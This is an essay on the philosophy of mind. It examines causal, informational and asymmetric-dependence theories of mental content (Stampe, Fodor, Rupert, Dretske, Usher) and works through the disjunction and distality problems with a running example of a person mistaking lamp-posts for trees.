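Fodor's objections start with the choice between causes and background conditions. The diameter of a coin in his pocket varies with the air temperature if his body temperature is fixed, and with his body temperature if the air temperature is fixed. Fodor sees no reason to say that the coin represents the air temperature, with a normal body temperature as a background condition, instead of the other way round. A thermometer also works only in the right conditions, such as a vacuum in the tube, but we know these are background conditions because people intended the thermometer to measure the air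 temperature. A naturalistic theory can't use intentions at this stage.

Stampe's own example has the same weakness. He says that wood-boring insects might also produce rings, and he wants these to misrepresent the tree's age. Fodor first asks whether they are tree rings at all. They may only look like rings, just as marks left by wind in sand may look like an English sentence without being one. Even if we call them rings, we know only that rings represent the tree's age if they form in normal conditions. It doesn't follow that rings formed in abnormal conditions also represent its age, rather than the insects' activity.

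This seems to be the most damaging objection, because it applies to the very cases the theory was meant to explain. Even if T means "tree" in daylight, why doesn't it mean "tree or lamp-post" in fog, when both trees and lamp-posts cause it? Stampe needs T to keep its daylight meaning when conditions change, but an account of what happens in daylight doesn't guarantee this. A critic can even deny that T means just "tree" in daylight, and say that it always means "tree in daylight and in plain view", since that is what causes T in normal conditions.

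Fodor thought at the time that functions might fill this gap. If tree rings had the function of recording years, a badly formed ring would still have that function, and so could record a year incorrectly. Stampe had also appealed to functions. The proposal depends on a good naturalistic account of what functions are.

Any theory of this kind still implies that a state that arises in normal conditions must be true. That is hard to believe if normal conditions are just the everyday ones. If Ana sees a well-made plastic oak in clear daylight, she will wrongly take it for a tree. We could add "no convincing fakes" to the list of normal conditions, but only because we already know that T is supposed to exclude fakes. Fodor recognised that guaranteeing truth in normal conditions is close to verificationism, the doctrine that truth is what we would believe in ideal circumstances. He was willing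 to accept this for the sake of a workable theory, and saw no reason why a naturalist shouldn't. By 1987, however, he had given up the appeal to normal conditions and was arguing instead that the wrong causes of a state depend on the right one.

### Rupert's best test

Robert Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, keeps actual causes and drops normal conditions. Rupert assumes that we think in a system of language-like inner symbols, so T would be one of these symbols. The theory then compares how efficiently different kinds of thing cause it. For a given person up to a given time, the success rate of kind K for T is

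(occasions on which a K caused T) ÷ (occasions on which a K caused any inner symbol at all).

T refers to the natural kind with the highest success rate. Rupert counts a kind as natural if it is useful to a successful science that doesn't explain things by beliefs and meanings. Gold and tigers are typical examples.

To apply this to Ana's record, we need to know what happened when T didn't occur. Suppose that she mistook the twentieth tree, a bare trunk at dusk, for a lamp-post, and that she recognised the other six lamp-posts correctly. All thirty encounters then caused some symbol, so they all count. Trees caused T in 19 of 20 encounters (95%) and lamp-posts did in 4 of 10 (40%), so T refers to trees. (If Ana hadn't noticed the twentieth tree, it wouldn't count, and the figure for trees would be 19 of 19.) The four lamp-posts in the fog caused T, but T doesn't refer to them, so Ana was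 wrong about them.

Rupert compares rates rather than totals, which can change the result. Suppose Ana moves to a foggy street and meets a hundred more lamp-posts, which also cause T 40% of the time. Lamp-posts have now caused T 44 times and trees only nineteen, but trees still have the higher rate. Rupert guesses that horses cause perhaps only 5% of his own horse thoughts, since most of them come from conversation or from other thoughts. But when a horse does make him think of something, he almost always thinks of a horse.

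The rates also help to choose among the many kinds that each thing belongs to. Each tree that Ana meets is also a plant. If thirty of the seventy other things in her record were shrubs, grasses and flowers, and each caused some other symbol, then plants score only 19/50, or 38%. Narrower kinds are harder to handle. If twelve of the twenty trees were oaks, and all twelve caused T, then oaks score 12/12, which is higher than the rate for trees. Rupert's answer is that when several kinds have roughly equal rates, well above the rest, T refers to all of them. Oaks and trees taken together are just the trees, so T refers to trees, as it should.

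The theory can also deal with some of the stranger causes. Ana's heart contributes to everything she thinks, because without it she wouldn't think. If every encounter in the record caused some symbol, her heart helped cause T 23 times out of 100, so it scores only 23%. A similar argument probably works for LSD, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests would produce different symbols on different occasions. An electrode in the right place might produce T every time, but most people never have one. Rupert mostly counts only what has actually happened, although he allows that what would have happened may sometimes matter.

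The acorn question is harder to exclude. If people have asked Ana the question ten times and she has thought of a tree each time, it scores 10/10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child who often hears "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but has rarely met a pig and doesn't always recognise one. The question would then be a more efficient cause of the child's symbol for pigs than pigs are. Rupert could reply that a question is not a natural kind, since utterances in different voices and accents count as the same question partly because of what they mean. This may not work, because we can also group utterances by their sounds.

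### How much depends on natural kinds?

Rupert's theory depends more on its restriction to natural kinds than it may seem to. Without the restriction, the simple disjunction "trees or lamp-posts" would still lose to trees, since it scores 23/30, or about 77%. But if Ana met exactly four lamp-posts in fog, then "trees, or lamp-posts in fog" would score 23/24, or nearly 96%, and just beat trees. Rupert excludes this category because no science has any use for it. He compares such categories to the class of all solid objects that have ever shattered a car windscreen. We can describe that class in physical terms, but we wouldn't expect it to appear in a law of physics or biology.

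Rupert gives two reasons for the restriction. Naturalists want to explain reference using the kinds that the sciences already recognise, so they have no reason to consider others. Psychologists also seem to explain more when they assume that people think about uniform kinds. These are sensible reasons for a psychologist to ignore "trees, or lamp-posts in fog". But they are less convincing as an account of what makes Ana's state about trees, because they rule out the disjunction before anyone looks at how she responds to anything.

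Strictly, the restriction also excludes lamp-posts, because they are artefacts, so they were never rivals to trees. Rupert's own example uses a natural rival, a cow that someone mistakes for a horse on a dark night. Trees themselves are a doubtful case because they don't form a single evolutionary branch. An oak is more closely related to a rose than to a pine. But Rupert's standard is liberal, and it may be enough that ecologists find the category useful.

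The restriction matters most for the distality problem. T occurred in all 23 encounters in which P occurred, so P scores 100%, while trees score 95%. If trees can act on Ana only through her senses, then every time a tree causes T, some sensory pattern causes it too. On our assumption, that pattern also causes T when there is no tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests replying that such patterns are not natural kinds, and warns that this may be the only reply available.

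The reply succeeds if trees produce thousands of different patterns on Ana's retinas that have nothing in common except that they cause T, because those patterns are then as much of a mixture as the windscreen-breakers. But if P is something simple, such as a dark upright edge with a ragged top, a physiologist of vision might well find it a useful category, and then the reply fails. So the reply is better suited to concepts that Ana can apply in many different ways than to simple perceptual states.

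Rupert intends the rule only for some of the simplest concepts. It covers a symbol only if the symbol isn't made up of others and the thinker has no intentions that help settle what it refers to. His best candidate is an infant's symbol for objects in general. The symbols of an adult like Ana probably need further principles, which would use contents this rule had already fixed. Rupert could say that even an infant's concept of an object is at least one step removed from the senses, and he doubts that the earliest stages of sensation represent natural kinds.

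A different list of rules for comparing causes wouldn't obviously help. *Disjunction and distality* (Roche and Sober 2019) considers eight basic theories that rely only on causes and probabilities, and 240 combinations of them. Some solve the disjunction problem and others solve the distality problem, but none solves both. Ana's record helps show why this is difficult. A tree is present in 19 of the 23 cases where T occurs, and a tree or lamp-post is present in all 23, so the disjunction scores higher on this measure. T occurs in 19 of the 20 cases where a tree is present, but in only 23 of the 30 where a tree or lamp-post is present, so this second measure rules out the simple disjunction. But P scores 23/23 on both measures.

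Newer theories based on correlations have similar trouble. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that these theories still don't fully account for error and place what a state is about at the wrong point in the causal chain. Rupert's theory isn't a counterexample to the result about probabilities, because the list of natural kinds, not the success rates, excludes P. Karen Neander's solution to the distality problem also uses something besides probabilities, namely biological function.

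## Can the theory of information say what a brain state is about?

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a theory of communication that let engineers measure how much information a telephone line can carry. Fred Dretske thought the same mathematics could help explain how a brain state comes to be about something. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he therefore considered what a state's occurrence makes certain as well as what causes it.

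### Shannon's amounts and Dretske's contents

Shannon's theory starts with a source that could be in any of several conditions. Throwing a fair die, for example, reduces six equally likely outcomes to one, which generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. One bit is what we gain by learning which of two equally likely things has happened. How much of this information reaches a receiver depends on how much the signal changes the probabilities of the conditions at the source. If the signal and source are independent, the signal carries no information about the source. Adams explains in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* that this theory appealed to Dretske because we can treat the world as the source and a mind as the receiver.

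Engineers mostly want averages, because a line has to cope with whatever people send over it. But averages leave out what the messages are about, as Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out. We can average the amounts of information in the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married, but we can't average the news itself. So Dretske kept Shannon's conditional probabilities, dropped the averages, and defined what a single signal carries. A signal r carries the information that C if and only if

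Pr(C | r, k) = 1, while Pr(C | k) < 1.

Here C is a condition at the source and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading makes this certain. Knowledge looks out of place in a naturalistic definition, but Dretske held that we can eliminate k by applying the definition again to the signals from which the receiver learned it. In Ana's case we can ignore k.

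The probabilities have to reflect laws, so if Ana's phone just happens to ring whenever a stranger's does, neither ring carries information about the other. Similarly, if all the spheres in a room just happen to be plastic, a neural state can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, much as Ana can think of the oak without thinking of the oldest living thing in the county. But because it is a law that water contains oxygen, any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen, whereas Ana can believe that something is water without believing that it contains oxygen.

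Information also can't be false. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck. Information in this sense is therefore close to Grice's natural meaning, and T could carry it even if T couldn't be wrong. Dretske needed a further step to get from information to belief, which can be false.

### Why the probability has to be 1

Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough for T to carry information. T might make it 0.9 probable that there is a tree ahead and 0.9 probable that something ahead is in leaf. If the two are independent given T, the probability of both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. T would carry each piece of information but not the two together, which Dretske found unacceptable.

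Chains of signals raise a similar difficulty. Dretske accepted that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He called this the xerox principle, since a good copy of a good copy still shows what was on the original page. The principle fails if the threshold is 0.9. If each of two links is 0.9 reliable, and A never holds when a link has failed, then A is only 0.81 probable at the end of the chain. After seven such links, A is less than 0.5 probable, even though every link meets the threshold. This matters for Ana because everything she sees reaches T through a chain.

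Dretske's remaining reason concerns knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we don't know that it is red just from knowing the bag's contents. Raising the proportion of red balls doesn't help as long as one white ball is left, so any probability threshold below 1 would be arbitrary.

Suppes, in *Probability and information* (1983), replied that we should expect the losses in conjunctions and chains. Information decays as it passes from one person to another, and we allow for this. Staff who know only a lawyer's travel plans still have information about where the lawyer is. Geiger counters miss some particles and sometimes click when there are none, but it would be absurd to conclude that an experiment using them conveyed no information. Suppes seems right. Dretske's case for requiring a probability of 1 is strongest when applied to knowledge, and Ana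 can have a thought about a tree without knowing that there is one.

### Strict information leaves out the tree

We can apply the definition to Ana's hundred encounters by treating the proportions in her record as probabilities. Pr(tree | T) is 19/23, or about 0.83, so T doesn't carry the information that there is a tree, even on the nineteen occasions when a tree caused it. But Pr(tree or lamp-post | T) is 1, so T does carry the information that there is a tree or a lamp-post. If T's content is just the information it carries in this strict sense, the disjunction problem is as bad as before.

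T also carries the information that the retinal pattern P has occurred, since it makes that certain too. Dretske holds that a belief has a single content because it keeps one piece of information and drops the rest, as the statement "that is an apple" leaves out the colour and size that a photograph shows. Fodor takes the content to be the most specific information that the state carries. On Ana's record, that would be the information that P occurred, because P occurred in only 23 encounters, while 30 involved a tree or a lamp-post.

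Even the disjunction has probability 1 only if we ignore the possibility that LSD or an electrode caused the brain state. Dretske answered that information always depends on "channel conditions" that we treat as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, or someone could tamper with the wires. If we counted every such possibility, no instrument would carry any information, just as no refrigerator would be empty if we counted air molecules as contents. So we set the probability of these possibilities at 0.

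Adding clear air to the channel conditions would exclude the four lamp-posts and make Pr(tree | T) 19/19, but Dretske's own examples count against doing so. If Jimmy has a twin who might walk through the door, we can't know by looking that the person is Jimmy, even if the twin rarely comes home at that hour. Lamp-posts in fog are at least as real a possibility for Ana, who has met four of them. Dretske also admitted "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding which conditions are stable enough, and argued that our concept of knowledge contains the same element. That may be a fair defence of an account of knowledge, but it is less helpful for explaining content, because what is practical depends on somebody's purposes, and purposes are already about things.

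Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, notes that Dretske also gave a second definition, which requires a law that the signal doesn't occur without the condition. Dretske presented this as an interpretation of the first, but Scarantino argues that the two are different. For example, the twenty-three cases out of twenty-three in Ana's record give a proportion of 1, but they don't establish a law.

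### The learning period

Dretske's remedy was to separate the information a state carries now from the information it developed to carry. He compared beliefs with maps. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to show water, and it still means water where a mapmaker has put a lake in the wrong place. Nobody assigns such a role to a neural state, but Dretske thought the state could acquire one through learning.

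Suppose that when Ana was a small child, her parents showed her trees and other things in good light and corrected her mistakes until T occurred when, and only when, she saw a tree. At that stage Pr(tree | T) was 1, and this fixed T's content. When a lamp-post in fog triggers T years later, T still has the content "tree", so it is false. Dretske's example is a child who has learned to recognise birds and then calls an aeroplane a bird.

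Learning also helps explain why a child's concept of water isn't a concept of oxygen, even though everything the child learns to call water contains oxygen. Dretske replies that we can test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but don't produce the response. The concept depends on which properties of the signals actually produce the response. Dretske didn't try to explain how the child learns to pick out birds or water, and said that as far as he was concerned it was "a miracle".

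Fodor thought the proposal "ingenious but hopeless". He could see no principled point at which a person stops learning a concept and simply uses it. People go on refining their concepts for years, yet on this proposal the truth or falsity of a thought can depend on where the boundary falls. If a lamp-post in fog first causes T a day before the learning period ends, it helps to fix T's content, but a day later it would produce a mistake. The proposal also leaves out any innate representations.

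Fodor's main objection would apply even if learning had a definite end. No foggy lamp-post appeared while Ana was learning, but if one had, it would have caused T, just as it did later. So even during training T was linked to trees or foggy lamp-posts, though only trees turned up. Dretske can't easily dismiss causes that never occurred, because he insists on laws, which cover what would have happened. He had also relied on such causes. In an example that Fodor discusses, a planet has both water and a different liquid that looks just like it. Dretske held that someone who had learned the word "water" only from the second liquid would have a concept that covered both, since either would have triggered it.

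Dretske could answer that Ana's parents would have corrected her if she had called a lamp-post a tree. Fodor replies that T's content then depends on what the parents intended to teach her, and a naturalistic theory can't start from intentions. This is a good objection to a theory that relies on teachers, but a child can be corrected without one. If she runs to a lamp-post for shade, she won't find it, whatever anyone intended. Dretske later developed an account of this kind, based on what a state acquires the function of doing. On that account, T's content depends on what happens when Ana acts on T, and not only on probabilities.

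Training also does not solve the distality problem. Some retinal pattern came before T in every lesson, and no parent could have shown Ana a tree without causing one.

### Measuring the gain in bits

According to Artiga and Sebastián, informational theories lost support partly because it is so hard to find two states in nature such that one makes the other certain. Newer theories ask instead which condition has the closest statistical tie to a state. One common measure is the gain in bits:

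log₂ [Pr(C | T) ÷ Pr(C)].

Before we know whether T has occurred, the probability that Ana is looking at a tree is 0.20. Given T, it is 0.83, about 4.1 times as high, a gain of 2.05 bits. The probability of a tree or a lamp-post rises from 0.30 to 1, a gain of only 1.74 bits. The tree now gains more than the disjunction, so we can say that Ana was wrong in the fog. The table adds two other measures and three other candidates. As before, it assumes that twelve of the trees were oaks, all of which caused T, and that Ana met exactly four lamp-posts in fog.

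| Candidate content | Probability before | Probability given T | Gain in bits | Rise in probability | Average information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.20 | 0.83 | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Tree or lamp-post | 0.30 | 1 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Tree, or lamp-post in fog | 0.24 | 1 | 2.06 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Oak | 0.12 | 0.52 | 2.12 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Retinal pattern P | 0.23 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

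The last column is Shannon's own measure, which also counts the cases when T doesn't occur. The disjunction scores higher than the tree on that measure and on the simple rise in probability. So the tree's higher score depends on choosing the gain in bits, and a defender of informational theories needs a reason to choose it besides the fact that it gives the right answer.

Bayes's theorem explains why the gain in bits is higher for trees than for trees and lamp-posts together. By the theorem, Pr(C | T) ÷ Pr(C) equals Pr(T | C) ÷ Pr(T). Since Pr(T) is 0.23 whatever the candidate, the ranking depends only on how often T occurs when the candidate is present. For trees and lamp-posts together, that rate (77%) is the average of the rates for trees (95%) and lamp-posts (40%), weighted by how many of each Ana met. Adding a less reliable cause therefore always lowers the score. But this also means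 that the bits rank the candidates much as Rupert's success rates do, so without a restriction to natural kinds, the foggy disjunction still scores narrowly higher than trees, and oaks also score higher.

The psychologist Marius Usher proposed a theory of this sort in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). For T to be about trees, Usher requires a causal connection between trees and T. Trees must also produce T more reliably than anything else does, and T must make a tree more probable than any other state does. If Ana has a lamp-post state that has occurred seven times, once because of a bare trunk at dusk, the probability of a tree is 1/7 given that state and 19/23 given T. T passes both tests if we set aside P and the other awkward candidates.

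Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that mistakes needn't involve any malfunction, because brains are noisy and some errors are normal. The theory allows a state to be wrong most of the time. For example, a nervous animal might hear a thousand rustles, ten of which come from predators. If its alarm state occurs for all ten and for 90 of the 990 harmless ones, the alarm is wrong nine times out of ten. But it raises the probability of a predator from 0.01 to 0.10, a gain of about 3.3 bits, and lowers the probability that the rustle is harmless. So the state can be about predators, which seems right.

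Usher also differs from Dretske by basing a state's content on its present responses instead of its training. In one experiment Usher describes, researchers trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, then changed the task. Some cells in the front of the brain that had responded to cats came to respond to a different feature, such as long legs. Usher holds that these cells now represent the new feature. Usher therefore doesn't have to say when learning ends, but content then depends heavily on which thing currently triggers the state most reliably.

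Artiga and Sebastián object that Usher's theory sometimes gives the wrong answer. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators that avoid bees avoid droneflies too. Bees might evolve to look less like typical bees than droneflies do, and then droneflies would set off the predator's state more reliably. On Usher's theory, the state would be about droneflies. But then it is hard to explain why the predator leaves such insects alone, since droneflies are good to eat. Its behaviour makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous". A defender could say that the state represents whatever looks like a bee, but people can think about bees themselves, not only about things that look like them.

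The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), suggested keeping the whole list of changes in probability instead of choosing one item from it. For T, the figure is 2.05 bits for trees and about 0.80 for lamp-posts, whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.17. For everything else it is minus infinity, because T rules everything else out. The list describes well what a neuroscientist could learn from T, but the only plain statement it supports about the scene is that there is a tree or a lamp-post, which was true all 23 times.

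Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, defends a related view as an account of natural meaning. To explain error, Isaac looks to cases that break an assumption of information theory, roughly that a source has the same statistics in any long stretch. Ana's foggy evenings might be such a case. We would still need to say why the clear days, and not the foggy ones, set the standard for T, and this is much the same difficulty we met with the learning period.

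### Why the nearest cause wins

Much of this work, including the theory in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass, 2020), addresses misrepresentation and the disjunction problem. The retinal pattern is a separate test. P has the highest or joint-highest score in every column of the table comparing it with other candidates.

This isn't an accident of Ana's record. Roche and Sober prove that the nearer cause must win on the gain in bits, given two assumptions. Causes raise the probability of their effects, and the tree affects T only through P, so that once we know whether P has occurred, the tree makes no further difference to whether T does. It follows that

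Pr(T | tree) = Pr(T | P) × Pr(P | tree) + Pr(T | no P) × Pr(no P | tree).

For Ana this is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95, an average of how often T occurs with P and how often it occurs without P. It can equal the first only if every tree produces P, and one of Ana's twenty didn't. Roche and Sober prove similar results for the rise in probability, for the usual correlation coefficient, and for a theory that uses Shannon's average. They also found a measure, comparing the squares of the probabilities before and after, that can solve both problems in some cases. They don't recommend it, because it fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction problem. In Ana's case it gives the tree 0.64, the disjunction 0.91 and P 0.95, so P again scores highest.

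Dretske stressed that endlessly varied sensory inputs can lead to the same belief and may have nothing physical in common except the information they carry. Suppose, then, that T followed a different retinal pattern on each of the 23 occasions. Given T, each pattern has a probability of only 1/23, far below the tree's 19/23. But each pattern had a probability of 1/100 to begin with, so its gain is still 2.12 bits. If we group the 23 patterns together, the group gets exactly the same score as P. Varied inputs therefore help only if we have some other reason to exclude both the individual patterns and the group.

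A brain state can have a closer statistical tie to an intermediate step in the causal chain than to the thing it is thought to represent. Artiga and Sebastián discuss the fusiform face area, a brain region that scientists usually take to represent faces. Its activity is probably more closely tied to earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, than to faces. Yet nobody concludes that this region is about the thalamus. Shea (2013) observes in *Naturalising Representational Content* that a state that corresponds only roughly to predators may correspond more tightly to a patch of shadow on the retina, but predators are still the more plausible content.

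The best explanation is that information measures how well one thing predicts another, and a thought needn't be about whatever it predicts best. The gain in bits is also symmetric, since T raises the probability of a tree by the same factor as a tree raises the probability of T. The measure alone therefore gives no more reason to say that T is about trees than that trees are about T. Usher's causal condition can settle the direction, but it can't exclude P, which also causes T. Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding biological function, so that T could have the function of representing trees even though it is more closely correlated with P. They also recognize that this creates a problem for an informational theory, because if T's function can override its strongest correlation, it is no longer clear how much the correlation contributes to what T is about.

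## Do mistaken causes depend on the right one?

Jerry Fodor proposed determining whether T is about trees or lamp-posts by looking at how these causes depend on one another, because counting how often each causes T doesn't settle the question. He thought lamp-posts in fog cause T only because trees do, whereas trees would cause T even if no lamp-post ever did. Fodor published the idea in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content* (1990).

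Lancaster University's lecture notes *Fodor* illustrate this familiar kind of one-way dependence with naming and paging. People can have names without being paged, but they can't be paged by name unless they have one. Paging therefore depends asymmetrically on naming.

### The conditions

Fodor's version concerns laws that hold only if other things are equal, like the laws of geology, as Hilary Putnam explains in *A Theory of Reference*. The one tree that Ana failed to recognise therefore doesn't refute the law that trees cause T. In the table, "X → T" means that it is a law that Xs cause T, and "C(X, T)" means that an X has actually caused T at least once. "¬" means "not", and "A ⇒ B" means that if A were true, B would be true. Y is anything other than a tree.

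| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Law | It is a law that trees cause T. | tree → T |
| Asymmetric dependence | Other things that cause T do so only because trees do, and not the other way round. | For every Y with C(Y, T): ¬(tree → T) ⇒ ¬(Y → T), but not: ¬(Y → T) ⇒ ¬(tree → T) |
| Same time | If the link from trees broke now, the other links would break now. | ¬(tree → T) at time t ⇒ ¬(Y → T) at time t |
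| Actual history | Some tree has caused T. | C(tree, T) |
| Robustness | Something other than a tree has caused T. | C(Y, T) for some Y |

The first three conditions are the core of the theory. The last two appear in the 1990 version, which Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis* sets out and criticises. Fodor included robustness because nearly everything has lawful causes, so the first condition alone would give nearly everything a meaning. He called this result "pansemanticism". The actual-history condition deals with look-alikes, though it makes thoughts of unicorns harder to explain. Fodor offered the conditions only as sufficient for content. A state that meets them is about trees, but other states might get their content another way.

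Fodor therefore doesn't need a special situation, such as normal conditions or a learning period, in which only trees cause T. Other things, including other thoughts, can cause T at any time, as long as their links to T depend on the link between trees and T.

### Breaking the links

If trees stopped causing T, lamp-posts in fog would stop causing it too, because they cause it only by looking like trees. But if lamp-posts stopped causing T, perhaps because Ana had learned to check for a lamp at the top, trees would still cause it. The lamp-post link therefore depends on the tree link and not the other way round, so T means "tree" and Ana was wrong four times.

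It doesn't matter how many lamp-posts Ana meets. The category "trees, or lamp-posts in fog", which scored slightly higher than trees on several statistical measures, is now ruled out because it causes T only thanks to the trees in it. The question about acorns is ruled out too, since it makes Ana think of a tree only because T is already linked to trees. By contrast, Robert Cummins notes in *Covariance II* that when a concept really does cover two things, neither link depends on the other. For example, mothers and fathers both make Ana think of a parent.

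Cummins nevertheless thinks this result depends on how we imagine breaking the links. Trees cause T by having a certain look, and lamp-posts in fog cause T by sharing that look, so we could break the link from trees to the look, from lamp-posts to the look, or from the look to T.

| What changes | Do trees still cause T? | Do lamp-posts in fog still cause T? |
|---|---|---|
| The tree-like look stops causing T | No | No |
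| A blight stops trees from having that look | No | Yes |
| Lamp-posts in fog stop having that look | Yes | No |

Fodor needs the first change to show that the lamp-post link depends on the tree link, and the third to show that the tree link doesn't depend on the lamp-post link. If we use the first change for both questions, each link fails with the other. If we use the blight to break the tree link, the lamp-post link survives, so neither depends on the other. Cummins admits that a definition could specify which change to consider for which question, but he finds it hard to believe that such a complicated pair of conditionals is what *makes* a state about one thing rather than another.

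### Why the dependence must hold at one time

Pavlov's dogs show why Fodor needed the third condition. Food made the dogs salivate, and after enough pairings a bell did too. The bell made them salivate only because food did, and food would have done so without the bell. But salivation isn't a thought about food, and a dog that salivates at a bell hasn't made a false judgement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the third condition rules out such cases because the dependence is historical. The bell got its power to make the dog salivate from food, but it now has that power on its own. If food lost that power this afternoon, the bell could still have it.

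The same condition makes Ana's early lessons irrelevant. If she had learned about trees entirely from plastic models, trees would cause T only because the models once did, but we wouldn't want to conclude that T is about plastic models. Unlike Dretske, Fodor also doesn't have to say when learning ends. Cummins calls the restriction to present dependence "rather ad hoc", and the actual-history condition later made some of the past relevant again.

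### Electrodes and retinal patterns

In 1994 Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the problem of electrodes. An electrode in the brain could produce T even if trees couldn't, so its link to T doesn't depend on the link between trees and T. Electrodes could in principle trigger almost any brain state, so hardly any state would satisfy the theory.

The 1990 wording helps because it requires only T's *actual* causes to depend on trees, and electrodes have never caused T in most people. But suppose a surgeon once triggers T while operating on Ana. The theory then no longer implies that T is about trees, although her thoughts about trees would presumably continue as before. Fodor could exclude causes that bypass Ana's senses and reasoning, but he would then have to identify her reasoning without mentioning what any of it is about. He thought this was possible for beliefs in general, by describing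 their causal role.

The retinal pattern P is a harder case. Trees cause T only by producing P, so if P stopped causing T, trees would stop causing it too. But if trees came to look different, they would no longer cause T, while P still would. The link from trees to T therefore depends on the link from P to T, but not the reverse, and by Fodor's own test T is about P.

Fodor answered that in real life no single pattern plays this part. Ana can recognise a tree by its outline, its smell or the sound of its leaves. With suitable background beliefs, she can recognise it from almost anything, such as a neighbour's complaint about blocked gutters. A list of all these stimulations would never end, and Fodor held that a simple symbol can't refer to an open-ended list. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, doubts that this reply works but grants it for the sake of argument. Adams and Aizawa (1997),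 in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, reject Fodor's reasons for excluding such stimulations.

The encyclopedia argues that having many patterns changes the problem without solving it. If one pattern stops causing T, trees still cause T through the others. But if trees change so much that they no longer look, smell or sound as they do now, all the old patterns could still cause T. The second condition requires the patterns to depend on trees, and they don't. Fodor's reply may show that T isn't about a list of patterns, but it leaves him without a reason to say that T is about trees.

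He could insist that the patterns do depend on trees. Ana responds to the sound of leaves only because she takes it as a sign of a tree, and she would stop if T had nothing to do with trees. This seems true of Ana, but taking something as a sign of a tree is already a state with content.

### Things that nobody can tell apart

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart. Suppose both caused a state J in a jeweller of that time. Anything that stopped jadeite from causing J would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. The dependence is symmetric, so J can't mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". According to the encyclopedia, the theory doesn't allow J to mean "jade" either, even though that word applies to both minerals, because breaking the link from either mineral would also break the link from jade.

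Fodor did have a reply for look-alikes that nobody has met, such as XYZ, the philosophers' name for a liquid that looks like water but isn't H₂O. If XYZ exists only on a distant planet, it has never caused anyone here to think of water, so the actual-history condition excludes it.

Boghossian objects that this condition helps only while the look-alike stays far away. He imagines a substance, ABC, that differs from water only in gravitational fields too strong for any human to survive. If our lakes contained traces of ABC that occasionally caused someone to think "water", Boghossian thinks the ABC would be an impurity in the water, as iron pyrites is in a sample of gold. On Fodor's theory, however, the thought would cover both substances, because both have caused it and nobody could ever tell them apart. Fodor accepted that his theory makes what we can think about depend on what we can distinguish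 among the things that have actually affected us, and he considered this harmless. It seems less harmless if we think, as Boghossian does, that our thoughts can be about one of two different kinds even if we could never tell them apart.

### Which possibilities are nearest?

The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that any word could have meant something else. If the sound "cow" had meant "tree", trees would have caused people to say it and cows wouldn't have. Similarly, there could be a brain in which lamp-posts cause T and trees don't, so it can't be strictly true that nothing causes T unless trees do.

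Mariano quotes Fodor's reply that the dependence has to hold only if everything else stays the same. To reach Block's situation, we have to break one link and then separately set up another. Fodor therefore compared possible situations by how near they are to the actual one. T means "tree" if some situation in which only trees cause T is nearer than any in which other things cause T and trees don't.

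Much then depends on how we measure nearness. Fodor argued that a situation in which we apply "water" only to H₂O is nearer than one in which we apply it only to XYZ. We would have to be able to tell the two liquids apart in both situations, but in the second we would also have to give up our disposition to use "water" only for the same kind of stuff as our local samples.

Boghossian replies that the physical changes may not be equal. Perhaps a tiny alteration to the tissue in our noses would make XYZ stink, whereas making H₂O unmistakable would require enormous changes to us and our surroundings. Measured physically, the situation in which XYZ stinks could then be the nearer one. We can avoid this by weighting changes in what people intend by "water" more heavily, but then the measure of nearness relies on intentions. Boghossian concludes that the theory either gives the wrong answer or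 isn't naturalistic. Fodor could reject this way of measuring nearness, but he would need a replacement that doesn't mention meaning.

Putnam finds a similar problem with the ordinary word "soldier". People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". If they didn't, it seems much more likely that the word would have a different meaning than that everybody could spot an impostor without fail, which is a very remote possibility. But if the word had a different meaning, real soldiers wouldn't cause people to say it either, so the dependence would run both ways.

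Putnam also objects to Fodor's use of "cause". If any contributing factor counts as a cause, Ana's heart causes T. Trees wouldn't cause T without the heart's contribution, but the heart would still contribute to her brain states if trees no longer caused T. So the heart would count as more basic than trees. Fodor can reply that the heart is only a background condition, as we ordinarily would. But Putnam argues that what we treat as background depends on our interests, and interests are themselves about things, so this reply relies on the intentionality that Fodor is trying to explain.

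### Does Fodor have to explain the dependence?

Fodor wanted to explain T's meaning by the fact that lamp-posts can produce T only because trees can. But T is an electrochemical event, and we would expect many things to be able to produce such an event independently of one another. If we explain the dependence by saying that T means "tree" and Ana mistakes lamp-posts for trees, we assume the meaning that Fodor set out to explain. The encyclopedia attributes objections of this kind to William Seager, to Adams and Aizawa, and to Wallis (1995), in *Asymmetric Dependence, Representation, and Cognitive Science*, among others. Cummins also objects that the theory gets the order of explanation backwards.

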